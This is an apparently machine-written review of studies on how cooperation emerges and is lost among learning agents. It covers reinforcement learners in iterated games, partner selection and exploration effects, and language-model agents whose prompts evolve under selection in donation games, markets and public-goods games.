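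Merrill and McAvoy attribute the recovery to forgiving agents, which often cooperate after a partner defects and so allow exploitative partners to return to cooperation. They infer this from how strategies changed during training and did not test it by adding or removing forgiving agents.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* points to reciprocity as the cause instead. In its simulations, forgiveness almost disappeared before cooperation recovered, and the outcome depended on whether enough agents still reciprocated at that point. Its agents responded only to their partner's last move, whereas Merrill and McAvoy's also responded to their own, so both explanations may be right for their own models. The evidence for reciprocity is stronger because the researchers also derived conditions under which it leads to cooperation or defection.

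### Slow learners preserve reciprocity

The same study compared two populations of 2,500 agents that differed only in their learning rates. Each agent played all the others before adjusting its strategy, and b was twice c. When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting. When rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, it settled near generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that almost always responds to cooperation with cooperation and here also cooperates after about half of all defections.

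At first, every learner gained by cooperating less. Fast learners soon became defectors, but slow learners that began highly reciprocal changed little. By the time the slow learners had stopped forgiving defection, many of them still returned cooperation, which gave the others a reason to start cooperating again.

A further test supports this explanation. The researchers switched the varied population to equal, low learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed, and the population still recovered. The uniform population did not recover when they introduced varied rates at the same stage, because its reciprocal agents had already disappeared.

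Varied learning rates also helped cooperation survive disturbances. The researchers randomly changed the strategies of some agents in populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat. Over 500 trials each, populations with varied rates always regained full reciprocity, while those with equal rates never did.

Adding small random changes to learning also led a population with equal learning rates to cooperate, although an isolated pair still ended in defection.

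### Why earlier studies found defection with random partners

Before these results, experiments with Q-learning had suggested that random pairing leads to defection. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) compared agents paired at random with agents that chose their partners after seeing everyone's last move. Over 14 runs, the agents paired at random quickly learned to defect and kept defecting. Those that could choose were mostly cooperating after about 15,000 episodes, usually by playing something like tit-for-tat.

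In that experiment, each pairing lasted only one round. A defector moved on before its partner could respond, so an agent had almost nothing to gain from cooperating, as in the one-off game behind the erosion equation. McAvoy's agents played each partner for thousands of rounds before changing.

Merrill and McAvoy suggest three reasons for the earlier result: single-round encounters, Q-learning and too little training. They did not change these one at a time, but the single-round encounters are the most convincing explanation. Using the same Q-learning method for both, Geng and colleagues found defection in one-off games and cooperation in repeated ones, so the method itself does not prevent cooperation.

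Each agent in the 2019 study could see its partner's last move, so randomly paired agents could in principle reward a partner for how it had treated someone else. Geng and colleagues found that learners can come to cooperate through this kind of reputation. But they had programmed their agents to defect against anyone with a bad reputation, while the agents in the earlier study would have had to learn that response.

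### Choosing partners works only if agents differ

In the partner-selection study, Russell and colleagues proved when choosing partners can make cooperation advantageous. Each agent's probability of cooperating does not depend on what its partner did before. Under the main rule studied, a pair stays together only if both cooperated; otherwise, each agent gets a new random partner.

Suppose half of the population cooperates 90% of the time and the other half 10%. If an agent defects, its next partner will cooperate 50% of the time on average. If the agent cooperates, it keeps any partner that also cooperated, which is more likely to be one of the 90% agents. Its next partner will then cooperate 66% of the time on average. The difference, 0.16, equals the variance of the agents' cooperation rates. If everyone cooperated half of the time, the variance would be zero, and keeping a partner would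 be no better than replacing it.

For two-round episodes, the overall incentive to cooperate is

b × variance − 2c

because the agent pays the cost in both rounds but benefits from better partners only in the second. The variance of probabilities cannot exceed ¼, so b must be more than eight times c. (The paper says four times, which overlooks the 2 in this formula.) Longer episodes make the condition easier to meet. Keeping only pairs that both defected gives the same incentive in a two-round episode, because it leaves defectors stuck with one another. If pairs always stay together or always separate, the population ends in complete defection wherever it starts.

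That last result is consistent with Merrill and McAvoy's, because their agents could respond to a partner's previous move, while agents with a single probability of cooperating cannot reciprocate.

Russell and colleagues checked the theory with 30 simulations of 1,000 agents, using b = 3 and c = 0.1, for which the formula requires a variance of about 0.067. In the populations they illustrate, the variance started at only 0.05, but some agents still became reliable cooperators while others became defectors. Chance differences in the agents' experiences must have contributed to this split. A higher learning rate strengthens this effect. Even a population in which everyone started at 50% could develop a group of cooperators if the agents learned in large enough steps.

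Learning from small samples creates similar variation. In *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011), agents that updated after every five observations followed a jagged path around the smooth one the equations predict. Geng and colleagues calculated that this noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the number of observations per update, just as demographic noise shrinks with population size.

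In a stag hunt, where an agent does best by making the same choice as its partner, agents that started as defectors switched to cooperation sooner when they learned from smaller samples. But chance only helped them move between two stable outcomes. It would not make cooperation stable in a one-off public goods game, where each player does better by free-riding whatever the others do.

### Exploration can rescue or undermine cooperation

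Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about exploration. Geng and colleagues, who concluded in favour of it, modelled two agents in a prisoner's dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1. Any defection moved the agents into a poorer environment with zero payoffs, from which they had a 5% chance of recovering each round. The discount factor was 0.9, so the agents gave weight to future losses.

The agents received a bonus, of size η, for keeping their choices varied. At η = 0.5, they learned to cooperate from only about half of starting policies. At η = 1.5, they did so from every starting policy that gave both actions a nonzero probability. At η = 3 and above, the bonus began to undermine cooperation as well.

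Exploration helped because it weakened the agents' existing habits. Defectors tried cooperating often enough to keep the environment productive, and this made cooperating worthwhile. Without such a benefit, exploration cannot support much cooperation. In a one-off dilemma, the same equations settle at a cooperation rate of

1/(1 + e^(c/η))

This is always below one half, and is 34% when c = 1 and η = 1.5. Exploration thus prevents cooperation from disappearing, but free-riding remains more common.

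The opposing study, *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had one neural network control 900 agents on a grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. The researchers gradually reduced exploration over 95,000 training steps, then measured cooperation with learning switched off. Across 30 runs for each setting, cooperation fell steadily as early exploration increased, and fell furthest when defecting was most tempting. The network's estimates of the rewards for cooperating and defecting also became almost identical.

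*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* attributes much of the loss of cooperation to agents sharing one network that has no information about how far training has progressed. When the researchers gave the network both the current level of exploration and the stage of training, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. This is good evidence that the missing information contributed to the loss.

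The evidence that sharing a network increases the damage from high exploration is weaker. When the researchers divided the agents into ten groups with separate networks, high exploration did less additional damage. But these agents cooperated much less to begin with, so the researchers had to define collapse as falling below 15% cooperation, compared with 55% for the shared network.

Neither result gives a general rule. Exploration helped two agents break a habit of defecting in a game that already rewarded long-term cooperation, but it made the training signal less clear for a single network that hundreds of agents used in different situations. In the partner-selection experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, more exploration moved the population through the early, uncooperative stages faster but left it less cooperative overall, while too little exploration kept it from reaching the cooperative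 stage.

Very low exploration can also make agents look more cooperative than their incentives justify. Geng and colleagues found that two identical Q-learners with high initial expectations can keep cooperating in a one-off game. With b = 2 and c = 1, this happens only if they choose at random less than 29% of the time. Either learner would still earn more by defecting, but their estimates are too inaccurate to reflect this. A developer who measured cooperation at a single low level of exploration could mistake it for a stable result.

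### When a bottleneck could interrupt learning

Learned reciprocity calls for many different founders and a long T, almost the opposite of the settings that help bacteria. With n0 = 1, every agent in a team starts with the same strategy, so an agent that changes partners encounters little that is new. Merrill and McAvoy warn that a narrow range of starting strategies can make a population no better than a fixed pair. A single founder also removes the variance that makes partner choice worthwhile.

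Copying can also reduce variety in learning rates, because PBT gives each copy a learning rate close to the original's. The varied population that recovered cooperation had learning rates that differed by up to a factor of 39, and slow learners were essential to its recovery. Yet a program that selects for quick improvement may delete slow learners first.

Regrouping too early could have a similar effect. In a population of 50 agents that Merrill and McAvoy followed for 100,000 learning steps, exploitative strategies were dominant at step 20,000 and payoffs were low. By the end, most agents had moved towards cooperation. Copying the highest scorers at step 20,000 would probably have spread the exploitative strategies and removed some of the forgiving or reciprocal agents that the recovery depended on.

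## Language model agents selected over generations

A language model agent follows a prompt, the written instructions it receives before it acts. A program can copy and rewrite the prompts of successful agents without changing the model. The new agents inherit text, whereas the reinforcement learning agents described earlier inherited network weights or reward functions.

Two experiments have followed this kind of selection over many rounds. In the first, agents could all become richer by giving to one another. In the second, agents answered arithmetic problems without ever interacting.

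### Ten generations of a donation game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps others because a reputation for generosity may later bring it help from someone else. Each population had 12 agents that all ran on the same model. A generation had four steps:

1. Every new agent wrote a strategy of about one sentence. All agents started with 10 units of a resource.
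2. The agents met in random pairs for 12 rounds. One agent in each pair gave away as much as it liked, and the other received twice that amount. Agents alternated between giving and receiving.
3. The six richest agents survived and kept their strategies.
4. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own.

Before giving, an agent saw what share of their resources the recipient had last given away, and what the recipient's partner had given before that, up to three steps back. Agents were instructed to maximise their own resources and told that only the best half would survive.

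Wealth compounds in this game, so small differences in generosity have large effects. If everyone always gives 45% of what they have, the average agent ends with about 260 units. At 50% it ends with about 390, and at 100% with 30,720.

The researchers ran each model five times.

| Model | Average final resources over ten generations | Differences between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose | Cooperation grew in three runs and failed in two |
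| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Changed little | Several runs improved and then collapsed |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly | All five declined |

Strategies also became more elaborate. One first-generation Claude agent planned to give 40% in the first round and then match the average of the donations it could see. A tenth-generation agent started at 62% and used a weighted formula with a penalty for stingy recipients. The paper also prints GPT-4o strategies, in which the opening donation fell from 20% to 6%.

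In another version, a donor could punish a recipient by spending some of its own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude populations became richer with this option, while Gemini populations became much poorer. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters, compared with less than 0.1% for Claude.

### Whether the differences are founder effects

A founder effect occurs when a population differs from others because of the few individuals that happened to start it. The five Claude populations may be an example. They used the same model and instructions, but each began with a different random sample of 12 strategies. In the first generation, agents gave away an average of 44% and 47% in the two runs that failed, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded.

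Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a minimum level of early generosity to avoid ending in mutual defection. The agents' strategies make this plausible, because an agent that matches the donations it sees will give little among stingy agents and a lot among generous ones. Early differences in generosity can therefore persist.

But five runs are weak evidence for a threshold. Even if early generosity had no effect, the two runs that failed would be the two least generous one time in ten. First-generation donations also depend partly on how agents responded to one another, so they don't measure the founding strategies alone. A better test would start several populations from the same 12 strategies. If those populations ended up alike, while populations with different founders did not, the founders would be the likely cause.

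Even then, the effect would differ from the one in bacteria. A bacterium has one parent, but each newcomer in the donation game read the strategies of all six survivors and could combine ideas from several of them.

It is also unclear how much of the rise in cooperation came from selection. In six generations of the most successful Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted. This happened in only two generations of the best GPT-4o run. Claude newcomers also tended to be more generous than the survivors they learned from, while GPT-4o newcomers tended to be less generous. Claude may have made strategies more generous whenever it rewrote them, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule this out. In the Price equation, that part of the change would count as transmission rather than selection.

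### Evidence from newer models

All three models date from 2024, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the donation game with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest comparison, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), used a repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. A program then filled populations of 12 with four agents of each kind and let higher scorers replace lower ones until one kind took over.

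Without selection, each kind would win a third of the time. Cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. With GPT-5.4 Mini, they won 53% of 500 runs under the standard prompt, and 70% when the model had first criticised and revised its strategies. The worst result for cooperation came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose aggressive agents won 77% of runs in one setting, but they started as eight of the 12 agents and so would have won 67% by chance.

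Zúñiga Bolívar contrasts GPT-5.4 Mini's first place in the donation game with GPT-4o's last place, and suggests that cooperation depends on a model's generation as well as its maker. But the paper also reprints GPT-4o's results from an earlier version of the prisoner's dilemma test, where its cooperative agents also won 53% of runs under the standard prompt. The game may therefore explain the contrast better than the model's generation does. Partners in the prisoner's dilemma played 1,000 rounds together and could respond directly to each other's moves, while agents in the donation game had to rely on reputation.

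### A market that replaces bankrupt agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) removed strategic behaviour. Their agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. They were not told how the market paid, that they could go bankrupt or how well they were doing, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

Each population had 20 agents, which started with slightly different versions of one short prompt. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. The researchers compared three conditions:

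- **Accuracy market.** A wrong answer cost 500 units.
- **Token market.** Each token of output, a word or part of a word, cost one unit. Wrong answers cost nothing.
- **Neutral condition.** There were no payments. The program removed two agents at random in each round.

In both markets, an agent left the population when its balance fell below zero. The program then picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors, and Claude rewrote the parent's prompt for the new agent. Claude's instruction was only to vary the prompt, and it did not mention the market. In the neutral condition, any agent could become the parent.

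The researchers ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
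| Share of final agents in the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Prompts in the accuracy market came to recommend working step by step and checking calculations. Those in the token market told agents to show no reasoning, and one described the agent as "a silent calculator". Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though it neither rewarded nor penalised wrong answers. The model needed to write out its working to get the answer right, so prompts that saved tokens also produced more errors. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82.

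This resembles the *Myxococcus* experiment, where selection for one trait damaged another. Cooperation could change in the same indirect way if it depended on something a market charged for.

### Why the token market lost more lineages

In eight of the ten token-market runs, every final agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. Turnover was about two agents per round in both conditions, so the difference comes from which agents left and which became parents.

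The payment rules help explain why the token market was so severe. An average founder used 309 tokens and earned 100 units per round, so it lost 209 units each time and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Founders that gave unusually short answers lasted longer and supplied most of the replacements. The average agent was still losing about 60 units per round at the end, so bankruptcies continued.

The accuracy market was about as harsh at first. An agent had to answer 80% of problems correctly to break even, and the average founder lost 215 units per round. But many agents with rewritten prompts exceeded 80%. By the last round, the average agent was earning about 70 units, and few agents needed replacing.

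The token market therefore produced something like a bottleneck without anyone setting n0. Nearly all the later agents came from a few founders because the rest went bankrupt. These founders emerged through selection, whereas dilution in a microbial experiment picks founders at random.

### What the neutral condition adds

The neutral populations lost about 13 of their 20 founding lineages without selection, because small populations lose lineages by chance. The loss of lineages is therefore not enough to show that successful agents were replacing unsuccessful ones. Only the much greater loss in the token market is evidence of selection.

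In the neutral condition, Claude kept rewriting prompts, but nothing favoured one version over another. Answers became longer and more accurate on average. These changes were not statistically significant over ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate.

Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the accuracy market and by 29 in the neutral condition, so rewriting might account for part of the rise in the accuracy market. It probably accounts for less than half, because the neutral condition replaced agents almost three times as often, which gave any bias more chances to build up. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition, but token use was not, so selection may not have contributed to the increase in tokens in the accuracy market.

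The token market gives clearer evidence of selection. Accuracy and token use both fell, even though rewriting alone seemed to raise both, so selection must have been strong enough to reverse that tendency.

A similar control would settle much of the uncertainty about the donation game. The program could keep six randomly chosen agents in each generation and show newcomers their strategies without the scores. If Claude populations still became more generous, selection would not be the cause. Hiding the scores matters because newcomers that see them can deliberately imitate the richest agents when writing their own strategies, which is also a form of selection.

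### Narrow ancestry without competing groups

Groups do not compete to supply the next generation in either experiment. In the donation game, each population keeps its six richest members and adds six newcomers, whether its agents end with 400 units each or 20. Generosity makes a population richer, but as in soft selection, higher group output does not let it supply more agents. Agents also do not move between populations here.

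Within each population, an agent that gives less ends up with more unless others respond by giving less to it. Cooperation can therefore spread if reputations work well enough, as they may have in some Claude runs, but not through cooperative populations replacing uncooperative ones.

The agents in the token market had no shared benefit to produce, but their results show why narrowing a population's ancestry does not by itself promote cooperation. In most populations, all the remaining agents eventually descended from one founder, and they used few tokens and were usually wrong. If free-riding had been the most profitable behaviour, the same process would have spread it.

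If a developer filled teams from such a population, the agents within each team would be closely related, as they are after a bottleneck, but the teams would also be much the same as one another. Scoring teams by their output could not restore the lost behaviour until rewriting produced it again, because there would be no variance between teams to select on.

### Rival teams and factions

Some later studies put language model agents into groups, although the groups don't always compete to reproduce. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, divided six agents into two teams of three for a prisoner's dilemma tournament. They compared three versions of the tournament: one without teams, one where agents played only the other team, and one where agents played both teammates and rivals and the prompt asked for a high personal and team score. Two of the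 three models tested cooperated most in the last version. Phi-4 cooperated 43% of the time, compared with 21% without teams, and Qwen3 cooperated 32%, compared with 22%. Most of the extra cooperation was between teammates.

Rivalry between the teams may have increased cooperation, but the prompt also changed the agents' goal from personal success to personal and team success. The third model, Cogito, cooperated most when agents played only members of the other team. No agent inherited anything, so the experiment tested how models respond to instructions, not what selection favours.

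In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) evolved written rules for two opposing factions. Three cooperators followed one list of rules and three free-riders followed another, and a language model revised the lists in turn over 30 generations. The factions ended with almost equal scores, 0.777 and 0.782.

This is weak evidence that competition made the free-riders cooperate. Half of each faction's score depended on how fully agents used the common pool, and free-riding within the faction lowered the score, so the scoring already rewarded cooperation. When the researchers instead rewarded the free-riders only for lowering the cooperators' score, the cooperators averaged about 0.20. One faction's rules could not replace the other's in either version.

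An earlier project, *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and Niranjani, 2026), is closer to the shared reward networks. It selected rules by the score of a whole group of six agents. All six followed the same text, so n0 was effectively 1, as it was for the reward networks. The evolved rules scored much higher than general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest (0.249 out of 1), and higher than rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote knowing the goal (0.332).

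### Selection across many groups

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) show what changes when agents compete with members of other groups. Six players each had 40 units and could pay into a pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, they risked losing everything they had kept. The researchers measured five models' payoffs in groups with different mixes of models, then calculated which model would spread if agents imitated higher earners.

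When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B. It usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which often made the group miss its target. Everyone in the group faced the same risk, so an agent that contributed less always had a higher expected payoff than its companions. With a 90% risk of losing everything after a shortfall, groups of the selected models reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if models had been picked at random.

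In a population of 30, agents also competed with members of groups that had reached the target. Selection then favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always contributed an exact equal share, when the risk was 50% or 90%. At 10%, selection still favoured Qwen3-235B. The result also changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the models, so it does not establish a general advantage for fair shares, but it does show how selection within a single group can reward an agent for damaging that group.

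In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied group size instead. They told Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to be either collective or selfish and had them write thousands of strategies. A population of 512 agents then played in random groups for 2,000 generations, and agents tended to copy the model and attitude of those that earned more. In the table, welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

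| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why collective agents did better in small groups in the first and third games. As with a small n0, some small groups end up with only collective agents by chance, and those groups earn more.

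A further test in the paper counts against the explanation that selection acted on chance differences between agents' groups. Playing 16 games per generation instead of four should have averaged out each agent's lucky and unlucky groups and so reduced those differences, but the results hardly changed. Group size also affected how much an agent lost by cooperating. In the public goods game, a contributor got back half of its contribution in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. Agents could also respond to one another over 20 rounds, and a single agent has more influence in a small group.

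Even in groups of four, selection worked against collective agents, though less strongly than in large groups. Their share was 40%, whereas random changes of attitude alone would have kept it near 50%.

The most direct comparison of individual and group selection on prompts is *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents*, by Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues (2026). According to Huynh and colleagues' summary, prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection. One would expect this difference from the bacterial experiments and the robot teams, although here the inherited material is text.
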